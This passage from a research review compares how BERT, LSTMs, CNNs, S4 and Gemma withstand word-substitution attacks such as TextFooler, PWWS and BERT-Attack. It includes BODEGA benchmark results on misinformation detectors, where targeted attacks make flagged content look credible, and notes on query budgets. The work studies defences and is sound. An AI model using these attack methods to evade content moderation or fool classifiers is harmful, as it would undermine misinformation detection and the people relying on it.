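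In an example from Hsieh and colleagues, replacing "enjoyed" with "jammed" in "I truly enjoyed my visit here" changed BERT's label from positive to negative, even though none of the attention weights they show for BERT moved by more than about 0.01. The LSTM's label flipped when "cello" replaced "my", which cut the attention weight on "enjoyed" from 0.53 to 0.31.

Research on worst-case changes gives even less reason to credit attention with robustness. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that the bound on this magnification depends on the length of the text and the size of its vectors.

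For vectors of limited size, Castin and colleagues show that the constant grows no faster than the square root of the number of tokens. In BERT on real text, they found that it grew roughly as the fourth root. At that rate, going from a 20-word sentence to a 215-word review would make a layer's largest possible response about 1.8 times as large. This might contribute a little to all models' weakness on IMDB, in addition to the larger number of words an attacker can change.

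A convolutional layer has a finite Lipschitz constant, which depends only on its filter weights and limits how much a change in the input can change the output. CNNs still aren't robust in practice, so whether a layer has such a worst-case bound is a poor guide to which classifier will withstand a synonym attack.

### A recurrent network can forget a change

Hsieh and colleagues are right that a changed word alters every later state in a recurrent network, but the alteration can shrink along the way. An LSTM updates its cell state, which serves as its memory, by

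c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate f_t has values between 0 and 1, the input gate i_t controls how much new information enters, and g_t is that information. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, only 12% of a change to the cell state remains after 20 more words. The change can also persist by affecting later gates, so the actual decay may be slower.

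Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, added random noise to one token at a time and found that LSTMs reacted more strongly to tokens near the end of a text. A transformer with RoBERTa's design reacted about equally at all positions except the special marker at the front. Noise had a larger effect there, but a word-level attack can't replace that marker.

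Forgetting early words does not protect an LSTM from an attacker who can choose which words to change. If the final state depends mostly on the end of the text, the attacker can change words there. A bidirectional LSTM also processes the text in reverse, ending with the first words, so a change to those words hardly fades. If an attention layer uses the states at every position, as in Hsieh and colleagues' LSTM, the state at the changed word reaches the classifier without passing through further recurrent updates.

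State-space models are a newer type of recurrent network. One of them, S4, updates its state with fixed matrices instead of gates:

h_t = Ã h_{t−1} + B̃ v_t

y_t = C̃ h_t + D̃ v_t

Here v_t is the vector of the current word and y_t is the layer's output. Because these equations are linear, adding Δ to the vector of word j changes a later output y_t by exactly C̃ Ã^{t−j} B̃ Δ. The size of the change depends on the distance between the two positions, but not on the other words.

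Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, ran what they describe as the first tests of an S4 text classifier under such attacks. Its clean accuracy on IMDB was 88.1%. When trained with a method that limits how much a change in the input can change the output, it kept only 49.4% accuracy under PWWS, 42.6% under the particle swarm attack and 52.6% under TextFooler, and it did worse without the method. A bidirectional LSTM trained with the same method kept 76.8% under PWWS and 84.3% under the particle swarm attack. The S4 layer responds to a changed word in a simple, predictable way, but on this one dataset that did not make the whole classifier robust.

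Comparisons involving newer state-space models can control for size and training data. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) compares Mamba, a state-space model, with a transformer that also has 2.8 billion parameters and was trained on the same text. This isolates the effect of architecture much better than comparing BERT with an LSTM. However, the attacks are adversarial prompts to language models, so the results don't establish how either architecture responds to synonym substitution in a classifier.

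### Max-pooling can rest the decision on one word

Convolution limits the reach of a changed word more strictly than self-attention or recurrence does. With filters 3, 4 and 5 words wide, a word in the middle of a text falls into 12 windows. A 20-word sentence has 51 windows and a 215-word review has 636, so replacing one word in the review affects less than 2% of its windows. Keeping changes local is not enough to make a model robust, however, since WordCNN had the lowest accuracy of these models under TextFooler on all five of Jin and colleagues' classification datasets.

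Max-pooling can explain this. Take the sentence "A charming film with a clever ending" and a three-word filter that responds to praise. Suppose it gives 2.0 for "a charming film" and 0.4 for each of the other four windows. (The numbers are invented.) The attack replaces "charming" with "cute", and the first window falls to 0.5:

| | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest window (max-pooling) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
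| Average of five windows | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The change has five times the effect under max-pooling that it would have under averaging. The words that supply the maximum for many filters will often rank first in TextFooler's deletion ranking.

If a text repeats its praise, another window can give a filter nearly the same maximum, so the attack has to change that window too. Such repetition didn't protect Jin and colleagues' WordCNN on IMDB, where TextFooler reduced its accuracy to zero. Max-pooling can also help the attacker, because a replacement anywhere in the text can create a new maximum for a filter that favours the wrong label, even if the original word had no influence.

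Bouri and Saoud's models without any defence allow a closer comparison of convolution and recurrence, because the CNN and the bidirectional LSTM start from the same fixed GloVe vectors. On Yahoo! Answers, where the task is to sort questions into ten topics, the CNN is weaker under every attack. On IMDB it is very slightly stronger. The figures are accuracies in per cent, for the CNN and then the LSTM:

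| Dataset | Clean | PWWS | Genetic | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Answers | 72.6 / 74.7 | 6.8 / 12.2 | 7.2 / 9.6 | 4.9 / 6.5 |
| IMDB | 89.7 / 89.1 | 0.6 / 0.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 | 1.4 / 0.3 |

The largest difference is just over five points, and both models lose most of their accuracy in every case. Replacing recurrence with convolution affects accuracy much less than the attacks do.

### Random changes and chosen ones

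Other research measures how often a model's output changes when one part of its input changes at random. For functions on strings of zeros and ones, average sensitivity is the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit changes the output. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs on such strings with random labels. Both fitted the training data, but the transformers had much lower sensitivity.

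*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that on long inputs, a transformer can fit a highly sensitive function only with weights so finely tuned that small changes to them ruin the fit. Training is therefore more likely to find a less sensitive function. According to the paper, this is not necessarily an advantage on real data.

The evidence from text is mixed. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a RoBERTa-type transformer and an LSTM from scratch with the same number of layers and the same subword tokenization, which removes the main confounds in Hsieh and colleagues' comparison. They used two datasets, MRPC and QQP, where the task is to decide whether two texts have the same meaning. On MRPC, noise on a single token changed the LSTM's prediction 15% of the time and the transformer's 0.2% of the time. On QQP, the figures were 9% and 3%. However, very low sensitivity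 isn't always a good sign, because a model that gave every pair the same label would have a sensitivity of zero.

The difference in sensitivity disappears on sentiment tasks. Bhattamishra and colleagues replaced words in SST and IMDB texts with random words from the vocabulary and did not find that transformers became less sensitive than LSTMs. In Hsieh and colleagues' experiment on Yelp, the random attack likewise succeeded about 1% of the time against all three models. Most comparisons in which BERT is more robust are on sentiment, so the idea that transformers generally tend to be less sensitive can't easily explain its advantage.

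Average sensitivity is also a poor guide to robustness against an attacker who searches for the worst change. A 20-word sentence with 50 candidates per word has 1,000 possible one-word replacements. If 15% of them change the label, the attacker has 150 to choose from. If 0.2% do, the attacker still has two and needs only one. In Yang and colleagues' results on SNLI, BERT withstood random combinations of synonyms better than an LSTM did, but its inputs more often had at least one damaging combination. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) also criticises average sensitivity for changing only one token at a time, which matters here because most word-level attacks change several.

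In image classification, Vasudeva and colleagues found transformers more accurate than CNNs on images with blur, noise and simulated bad weather. But on images deliberately altered to cause errors, *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) finds no advantage for transformers once the CNNs use the same training recipe.

A classifier also needs some sensitivity to individual words. *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers* (2024) treats high sensitivity as a strength of attention because it lets one word matter in a long context. A model that ignored the difference between "good" and "bad" would resist many attacks but could not classify sentiment usefully. Low sensitivity can also prevent a transformer from learning the right rule. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained transformers on bit strings with random errors and found that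 they often learned a simpler function than the correct one. LSTMs also failed at this task.

### Four small networks of equal size

*The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) compared four types of network on SST-2, training 20 of each. All had about 40,000 parameters and used 50-dimensional word vectors. Only the first layer differed in type, and it was either fully connected, convolutional, LSTM or self-attention. All four types reached about 90% clean accuracy.

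The tests used reviews built from templates, with negation, mixed sentiment or sarcasm, instead of synonym attacks. One template produces sentences such as "It is false that this thriller movie is very good". The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| Test | Fully connected | CNN | LSTM | Self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 40.3 | 40.3 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Mixed sentiment | 47.1 | 49.9 | 51.1 | 54.9 |
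| Sarcasm | 51.4 | 46.8 | 55.8 | 52.4 |

Self-attention has no consistent lead over the LSTM, and neither does much better than guessing. After further training with examples of negation, the LSTM reached 63.9% and self-attention 59.5%, but the CNN reached only 42.5%. Its filters were three words wide, too narrow to cover both "false" and "good" in the sentence above. Separate windows limit how far a change can spread, but they also prevent the network from using one word to interpret another far away.

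BERT scored 79% on the negation templates. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested whether depth alone could explain this by training a very deep LSTM, which matched BERT's 90% clean accuracy but scored 58% on negation. They suspect that BERT's pretraining matters much more than its depth or attention, but they don't consider the question settled.

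## What pretraining and model size contribute

Pretraining might help because words such as "perfect", "flawless" and "spotless" can often fill the same gap in a text, so a model that has learned to fill such gaps should give them similar vectors. If fine-tuning on labelled reviews then links "flawless" with praise, the model should link "spotless" with praise too, even if "spotless" never occurs in those reviews. In a network that starts from random weights, the vector for a rare word depends on the few labelled texts that contain the word, and an attacker who tries enough synonyms will probably find one that was rare in those texts.

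Fine-tuning could undo some of what pretraining contributes. It changes all the model's parameters to fit a much smaller set of texts, and the usual training objective does nothing to keep the vectors of synonyms close together. Researchers call the loss of earlier knowledge during later training catastrophic forgetting.

### Does fine-tuning make a model forget?

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, looked at whether BERT-base and RoBERTa-base forget what they learned in pretraining. They argue that adversarial training makes forgetting worse, because attacked texts differ from the pretraining text and because the training takes several times as long. On IMDB, the parameters kept moving away from their pretrained values during adversarial fine-tuning, and they ended up farther away when the training gave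 more weight to robustness. This evidence is indirect because, as they acknowledge, parameters can move a long way without changing what a model computes.

Their remedy, called RIFT, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model during fine-tuning. Let S be the vector that the new model produces for a text, T the frozen copy's vector and Y the label. RIFT tries to maximise

I(S; Y, T) = I(S; Y) + I(S; T | Y)

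where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards vectors that predict the label. The second rewards vectors that also preserve what the frozen copy extracts from the text, beyond the label.

To increase the second term, RIFT takes N texts with the same label and alters each one. The new model's vector for altered text i should then resemble the frozen copy's vector for original text i more than its vectors for the other originals. The loss is

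−log [ exp f(ŝ_i, t_i) / Σ_j exp f(ŝ_i, t_j) ]

where ŝ_i is the new model's vector for the altered text, t_j is the frozen copy's vector for original j, and f measures their similarity. The N texts share a label because this loss pushes different texts apart, which would interfere with grouping them by class. Without that restriction, BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack fell from 77.2% to 76.1%.

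Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test texts from each dataset, changing only the second sentence of each SNLI pair. The table gives after-attack accuracy in per cent, for the genetic attack and then PWWS:

| Model and fine-tuning | IMDB | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 38.1 / 40.7 | 40.1 / 19.4 |
| BERT, adversarial | 74.8 / 68.3 | 75.7 / 72.9 |
| BERT, RIFT | 77.2 / 70.1 | 77.5 / 74.3 |
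| RoBERTa, ordinary | 42.1 / 45.6 | 43.4 / 20.4 |
| RoBERTa, adversarial | 70.3 / 63.3 | 82.6 / 79.9 |
| RoBERTa, RIFT | 73.5 / 66.3 | 83.5 / 81.1 |

RIFT improves on adversarial fine-tuning in all eight comparisons, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. It also raises clean accuracy, for example from 80.1% to 84.2% for RoBERTa on IMDB. Preserving pretrained features therefore seems to help, but the gain is small next to the 18 to 60 points that adversarial training alone adds. Too much preservation reduces the benefit. Tripling the second term's weight from its best value lowered BERT's result on IMDB from 77.2% to 76.2%.

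These gains were all measured in adversarial fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues say ordinary fine-tuning causes less forgetting. They report that preserving pretrained features during ordinary fine-tuning raised RoBERTa's clean accuracy on IMDB by about 0.3 points, but they give no result under attack, so their experiments don't show that a BERT fine-tuned the ordinary way has lost much robustness.

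*On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* gives more direct evidence on ordinary fine-tuning. Its experiments added a round of fine-tuning on 12,000 texts from a related dataset before the usual fine-tuning on 600 labelled texts from the target dataset. The 12 comparisons per model covered three datasets (hate speech, political bias and gender bias) and two attacks (TextFooler and A2T). The extra round raised the attack success rate in 11 of the 12 comparisons for BERT-base and in all 12 for RoBERTa-base. On average, the rate rose from 46.5% to 53.0% for BERT-base and from 41.5% to 49.0% for RoBERTa-base.

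Forgetting would explain this, and also why two larger models were less affected. Attack success rates rose in only five of the 12 comparisons for Phi-2 and seven for Gemma 2B. The researchers trained these models with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained parameters and trains a small number of added ones. But GPT-2 XL, also trained with LoRA, became easier to fool in nine comparisons, while the fully fine-tuned GPT-2 large did so in only six. The extra round may also have taught the models to rely on a few telltale words, which would make them easier to attack even without forgetting.

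### A recurrent classifier on frozen BERT vectors

A pretrained BERT has no label layer, so researchers can't run these attacks on it without some training on the task. The closest alternative is to freeze BERT and train a separate classifier on its output vectors. Bouri and Saoud did this with a bidirectional LSTM and attacked the resulting model with TextFooler on 500 IMDB reviews. This model and a fine-tuned BERT both had a clean accuracy of 92.1%. Under attack, the frozen BERT with the LSTM kept 90.6% accuracy, while the fine-tuned BERT kept 10.3%.

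If freezing BERT had caused this 80-point difference, fine-tuning would be responsible for nearly all of BERT's weakness. But the two models also differ in another way. Bouri and Saoud trained the LSTM with their robustness penalty and the fine-tuned BERT without it. The penalty uses a matrix M, in which entry M_ij is an upper limit on how strongly output i can respond to a change in input j. Training then minimises

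(1 − β) × classification loss + β × Σ M_ij

where β sets the weight of the penalty.

Even without BERT, this penalty raised the LSTM with GloVe vectors from 0.3% to 84.3% under the particle swarm attack, so the penalty alone could account for the 80-point gap. Other defences for BERT in the same comparison range from 9.5% to 84.4%, which also suggests that the training method matters more here than the source of the vectors.

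The 90.6% is also hard to interpret because the penalty limits how the LSTM responds to the vectors it receives, but not how much those vectors change. Replacing one word can change BERT's vectors at every position. Perhaps frozen BERT vectors change little when a synonym replaces a word, or perhaps the model's probabilities give TextFooler too little guidance to find the damaging changes that exist, as may have happened with Chen and Ji's LSTM on AG News. Bouri and Saoud themselves say that low sensitivity makes it hard for search-based attacks to find effective changes.

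Bouri and Saoud don't report a proper control, which would be the same LSTM on frozen BERT vectors without the penalty. If that model's accuracy also fell to about 10%, freezing BERT would have contributed almost nothing.

### BERT, RoBERTa and Flan-T5

Comparisons of RoBERTa with BERT suggest that more pretraining of the same kind helps a little at most. In Dong and colleagues' results for ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa's accuracy under attack is four to five points higher than BERT's on IMDB and one to three points higher on SNLI. About two points of this correspond to its higher clean accuracy, and the figures for the genetic attack on IMDB are uncertain by more than two points either way. In the transfer-learning experiments, before the extra round, RoBERTa-base was harder to fool than BERT-base on hate speech and political bias but slightly easier on gender bias. Wang, Xiao and colleagues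 found no advantage for RoBERTa under TextFooler on SST-2.

Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) report a much larger difference in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*. They tested BERT-base, RoBERTa-base and Flan-T5, a Google text-generating model that can classify text by following an instruction. No attack on RoBERTa or Flan-T5 succeeded, so they conclude that both are remarkably resilient.

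| Model | Attack | Clean accuracy | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | TextFooler | 48% | 45 of 48 |
| BERT-base | BERT-Attack | 35% | 7 of 7 |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-Attack | 35% | 0 of 7 |
| Flan-T5 | TextFooler | 35% | 0 |

RoBERTa's result is based on only seven texts. Flan-T5's sample was probably the same size, because its average of 167.57 queries is what seven attacks would give. But bad luck for the attacker can't explain the results. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, attacks on RoBERTa succeeded about half the time on IMDB. At that rate, seven failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. Wang, Xiao and colleagues' figures for TextFooler on SST-2 imply a success rate of 94%, which would make seven failures in a row practically impossible.

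The clean accuracies suggest a problem with the models. SST-2 has two classes, so BERT's 48% is no better than guessing, while other researchers' BERT models score above 90%. A classifier that gave every text the same label would be right only on texts with that label, and no attack could change its prediction. RoBERTa and Flan-T5 fit this pattern, with low accuracy and no successful attacks, but Gidatkar and colleagues don't list the predictions that would confirm it.

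The paper also says that RoBERTa answered questions from SQuAD v2, a dataset built on Wikipedia passages, but the model's inputs averaged fewer than nine words. It gives RoBERTa's clean accuracy as 35% in one place and 20% in another. It treats the 240 queries per attack on RoBERTa as a measure of the computation a defence needs, although the attacker makes those queries. The zero attack success rates it reports are therefore not good evidence that either model resists word-level attacks.

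### BODEGA: from one million to seven billion parameters

A larger benchmark covers a much wider range of model sizes. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduce BODEGA, which tests classifiers on four kinds of misinformation:

- **Hyperpartisan news**: whether a whole article comes from a strongly biased outlet.
- **Propaganda**: whether a sentence from a news article uses a propaganda technique.
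- **Fact-checking**: whether evidence from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim.
- **Rumours**: whether a Twitter thread starts from a rumour.

The 2024 version compares a bidirectional LSTM, BERT-base, and Google's Gemma at 2 and 7 billion parameters. The LSTM has no pretraining, not even in its word vectors. It has about a million parameters, nearly all in its embedding table. It uses BERT's tokenizer, so a difference in vocabulary can't explain any gap between the two. BERT-base has 110 million parameters, although the benchmark lists it at 340 million. The researchers fine-tuned all of BERT's parameters but used a form of LoRA for Gemma.

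BERT classifies unaltered texts better than the LSTM on all four tasks. The largest gap in F-score (0.94 against 0.75) is on fact-checking, which has the most training data, more than 170,000 examples. This contradicts Przybyła and colleagues' statement that BERT's lead is largest where training data are scarcest, the pattern one would expect if pretraining makes up for missing examples.

Eight attacks, six of them word-level, each tried to alter about 400 texts per task with no limit on queries. The BODEGA score of an altered text is the product of three numbers: 1 or 0 for whether the label changed, a measure of similarity in meaning, and a measure of similarity in spelling. A higher average means a more vulnerable model. Przybyła and colleagues judge each model by whichever attack scores highest against it. The table shows these scores for targeted attacks, which try to make texts that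 the model has correctly flagged look credible:

| Task | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Rumours, word-level attacks only | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The LSTM is the most vulnerable model on all four tasks, and BERT is the most robust on three. On fact-checking, the best attack scores 27% higher against Gemma 7B than against BERT. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that smaller models may suit content moderation better.

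On the rumour task, DeepWordBug, which misspells words instead of replacing them, achieves the highest scores against the LSTM and BERT. With word-level attacks alone, BERT is still the most robust, but the LSTM is no less robust than Gemma 7B. On the other three tasks, BERT-Attack achieves the highest score against every model, so counting only word-level attacks does not change the figures.

In BODEGA's targeted attacks, BERT was harder to fool than the LSTM with all six word-level attacks on all four tasks, although BERT-Attack fooled both models almost every time on hyperpartisan news. Chen and Ji's LSTM, which started from word2vec vectors, often did about as well as BERT. BODEGA's LSTM may do worse because it had no pretraining at all, but the tasks also differ, and settling the question would require testing an LSTM with pretrained vectors on BODEGA.

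### Why the larger models can look better or worse

With TextFooler alone, the larger models often look more robust than BERT. The table gives the percentage of texts whose label changed, in the order LSTM / BERT / Gemma 2B / Gemma 7B. The untargeted figures include any change of label, even from wrong to right, so only the targeted figures correspond to an ordinary attack success rate.

| Task | TextFooler, untargeted | TextFooler, targeted |
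|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 94 / 92 / 70 / 51 | 91 / 85 / 89 / 40 |
| Propaganda | 85 / 77 / 63 / 62 | 94 / 77 / 66 / 65 |
| Fact-checking | 82 / 70 / 65 / 63 | 75 / 49 / 38 / 40 |
| Rumours | 64 / 41 / 44 / 36 | 96 / 70 / 86 / 90 |

In the untargeted attacks, the percentage falls with every increase in model size, except between BERT and Gemma 2B on rumours. This doesn't contradict the BODEGA scores, because a model can resist TextFooler well and still be vulnerable to another attack. Taking a model's worst result out of eight attacks measures that vulnerability.

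On fact-checking, the choice of attack decides whether BERT or Gemma looks better. These are the success rates of the targeted word-level attacks, in per cent:

| Attack | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 85 | 62 | 76 | 80 |
| BAE | 48 | 27 | 26 | 31 |
| Genetic | 88 | 63 | 50 | 58 |
| TextFooler | 75 | 49 | 38 | 40 |
| PWWS | 73 | 47 | 33 | 37 |
| HowNet + swarm | 67 | 37 | 33 | 35 |

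Only BERT-Attack fools both Gemma models more often than it fools BERT. BAE fools BERT and the Gemma models about equally often, and the other four attacks fool BERT more often, though the swarm attack does so only slightly. BERT-Attack and BAE are the only two that take their replacement words from BERT. Words to which BERT assigns high probability may be less effective against a BERT classifier, as with BAE in Garg and Ramakrishnan's experiments.

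BERT-Attack can also change punctuation, which the synonym lists of the other attacks don't cover. Przybyła and colleagues inspected BERT-Attack's 20 best fact-checking examples against the LSTM and found that eight changed punctuation or individual characters. If Gemma is especially sensitive to such changes, that would also produce the reversal, but nobody has tested either explanation on this benchmark.

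On rumours, the direction of the attack matters more. All six word-level attacks fool Gemma 7B more often than BERT when they are targeted, so the source of the replacements can't explain the difference. In untargeted attacks, TextFooler fools Gemma 7B slightly less often than BERT. Only a third of the threads in this dataset are rumours, so the models may label a thread as a rumour with little confidence, and a targeted attack then only needs to push it back towards the more common label. This would also fit the propaganda results, where propaganda is the rarer class and the highest BODEGA score against every model is at least as high for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones.

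The two Gemma models have the same design and fine-tuning method, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing either with BERT. Gemma 7B is clearly more robust than Gemma 2B only on hyperpartisan news, where TextFooler's targeted success rate is 40% against 7B and 89% against 2B. On the other three tasks, their rates are within four points of each other, and with a few hundred texts that gap could be chance. BERT-Attack also needed about three times as many queries per news article against Gemma 7B (2,313) as against Gemma 2B (762).

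Size offers much clearer protection against misspellings. DeepWordBug's targeted attacks on fact-checking succeeded 64% of the time against the LSTM, 27% against BERT, 8% against Gemma 2B and 3% against Gemma 7B.

BODEGA also favours the attacker by allowing unlimited queries. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) uses the same four tasks and models but generally allows only 50 queries, because estimates of how many posts a social network accepts from one user each day range from 10 to 100. In the original benchmark, BERT-Attack's targeted attacks on fact-checking took an average of 207 queries against BERT and 174 against Gemma 7B, so many of them would have exceeded the 50-query limit.

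### Size within other model families

The transfer-learning experiments cover ten models in five families. The table shows the results after one round of fine-tuning on 600 texts. All results are averaged over the three datasets, and success rates are also averaged over TextFooler and A2T. An asterisk marks models trained with LoRA.

| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
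|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 74.4 | 46.5 |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 71.9 | 49.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 76.1 | 41.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 78.0 | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 73.7 | 43.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 74.1 | 40.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 762 million | 76.2 | 44.2 |
| GPT-2 XL* | 1.5 billion | 78.0 | 49.5 |
| Gemma 2B* | 2 billion | 75.2 | 55.9 |
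| Phi-2* | 2.7 billion | 79.4 | 50.0 |

Tripling the number of parameters makes little difference to robustness in the BERT and RoBERTa families. The paper says that the attack success rate fell with size in both, but its figures show a slight rise for BERT. The three largest models are the easiest to fool, although two of them are among the most accurate on clean text. They are also the only models trained with LoRA, so size may not be the cause.

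Average attack success rates hide large differences between tasks. The attacks succeeded against Gemma 2B on 67.7% of political-bias texts but 42.6% of hate-speech texts, where it was more robust than BERT-base. A test on one dataset could therefore suggest that a larger model is more robust or that it isn't, depending on the dataset.

DeBERTaV3-large and Gemma 3 were both easier to fool than smaller models in the earlier comparisons, so those results don't support the idea that larger models are more robust either.

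A model that classifies by following an instruction can also fail when the instruction changes. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues found that editing characters or words in the instruction substantially lowered the performance of Llama 3 and Flan-T5 on tasks including SST-2. An attacker who submits a review or a message usually can't control the instruction, so this weakness differs from the one TextFooler exploits.

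### Unfamiliar texts and attacked texts

Pretraining has a better-established benefit when test texts come from a different source than the training texts, for example when a classifier trained on film reviews labels restaurant reviews. Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2020 that pretrained transformers lose less accuracy than LSTMs and CNNs under such a shift. This is also called robustness, but the shift, like random replacement, doesn't target the model's weaknesses, so a model can label nearly all unfamiliar texts correctly and still be easy to attack.

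BODEGA's rumour task involves both problems. The training threads concern five news events, such as the 2013 Boston marathon bombings, while the test threads all concern a sixth, the 2015 Charlie Hebdo shooting. On the unaltered test threads, Gemma 7B handles the new event about as well as BERT, with an F-score of 0.72 compared with BERT's 0.75 and the LSTM's 0.62. But when TextFooler altered the rumours that each model had correctly identified, it fooled Gemma 7B on 90% of them, which is closer to the LSTM's 96% than to BERT's 70%.

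## Vocabulary, tokenization and where the replacement words come from

Synonym lists contain many rare words. BERT's tokenizer splits a rare word into pieces, while many word-level models use one shared "unknown" vector for every word missing from their embedding table.

### One rare synonym in two kinds of model

Suppose an attack changes "a glorious film" to "a splendiferous film", and WordLSTM has no entry for "splendiferous". The network receives the unknown-word vector between "a" and "film", so the attack has in effect erased "glorious". The correct label's probability falls by the same amount as when PWWS replaces "glorious" with its unknown-word marker. Any other synonym missing from the vocabulary would have the same effect.

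BERT might split "splendiferous" into "sp", "len", "di", "fer" and "ous". These pieces mean little separately, but the attention layers can combine them. If the word occurred often enough in the pretraining text, its representation may resemble that of "splendid", and substituting it for "splendid" would then hardly change the prediction. Testing this hypothesis would require comparing BERT's vectors for split words with its vectors for their common synonyms. The pieces could also cause errors, for example if "spotless" were split into "spot" and "less".

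Splitting also means that one replaced word can change several tokens. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) includes a theoretical analysis of robustness in terms of the largest number of tokens an attack can change. In a word-level model, this maximum equals the number of words the attack can replace, but in BERT it can be several times larger.

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) give an example that shows the effect of the unknown vector. They replaced "Storage" with eight other words in a news item beginning "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings", and measured how much each replacement lowered the log-probability of the correct label. Five of the replacements, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", had exactly the same effect as one another in each of the 12 word-level models, as if they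 were one word. Some of these models used pretrained tables such as GloVe, so their vocabularies probably came from the training texts rather than the full tables.

The effect varied widely. In one word-level model, each of the five unknown words lowered the log-probability by 4.14, which divides the probability by about 63. In three others, the drop rounded to zero. An unknown word is therefore not always harmful, which may partly explain why Chen and Ji's LSTM did so well on AG News. A known synonym can also do more damage than an unknown one. In the model with the 4.14 drop, "depot" lowered the log-probability by 6.38.

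In BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT), none of the eight words lowered the probability by more than 0.02, or about 2% of its value. Yuan and colleagues also found that BERT-type models spread their reliance over more of the words in a text, so "Storage" may have mattered little to these three in the first place. The result therefore doesn't show that they had learned the meaning of "entrepot".

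### How much damage comes from rare words

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, measured how often the original and replacement words occurred in the training texts. When PWWS attacked an LSTM on IMDB, the mean natural log frequency was 6.4 for the original words and 3.5 for their replacements, so the replacements were about 18 times rarer.

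Even randomly chosen WordNet synonyms were much rarer than the original words, so rarity alone doesn't show that the attack exploited rare words. A better test is whether the most damaging synonym is rarer than a random one. Mozes and colleagues tried both kinds of synonym on randomly chosen words in IMDB reviews. Among replacements that occurred in the training texts, the average log frequency against the LSTM was 4.4 for random synonyms and 3.2 for the most damaging ones. Against the CNN, the averages were 4.4 and 3.9, and against RoBERTa both were 4.4. Rare words therefore seem to be a particular weakness of the LSTM, and to a lesser extent of the CNN, even when the model has a separate vector for each of them.

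They also tried to repair the attacked texts. One method replaced only unknown words, with randomly chosen related words that the model knew. The other replaced all words below a frequency threshold with their most frequent synonyms. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset and model | Clean | After PWWS | Unknown words replaced | Rare words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 86.0 | 10.2 | 27.4 | 70.2 |
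| IMDB, LSTM | 83.1 | 1.6 | 17.3 | 57.1 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 93.4 | 41.0 | – | 75.4 |
| SST-2, CNN | 84.0 | 28.1 | 47.4 | 58.1 |
| SST-2, LSTM | 85.2 | 28.6 | 49.7 | 67.2 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 94.9 | 57.4 | – | 78.2 |

Replacing unknown words recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy on IMDB and just over a third on SST-2. Unknown words account for some of the older models' accuracy loss, but probably not most of it. The estimate is rough because a random replacement can be a poor one.

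Replacing rare words with more frequent synonyms recovered about two-thirds of the LSTM's losses on IMDB, but it did almost the same for RoBERTa, which has no unknown words. Either rare words harm RoBERTa too, or the repair works because the synonym is sometimes the original word, which undoes the attack whatever made it succeed. In a preliminary experiment, Mozes and colleagues allowed only replacements as frequent as the originals. The attacks became much weaker, but the restriction also left fewer possible replacements.

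Most of BERT-Attack's success came from replacing words that BERT keeps whole, not words that it splits into subwords. When Li and colleagues made the attack skip every split word, accuracy after the attack rose only from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MNLI. This experiment concerns the words being replaced, so it doesn't show how BERT handles replacements that it has to split.

Subword tokenization alone can't explain BERT's robustness, since the LSTM in the BODEGA benchmark used BERT's tokenizer and was still easier to fool.

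### What decides whether a text fools a second model

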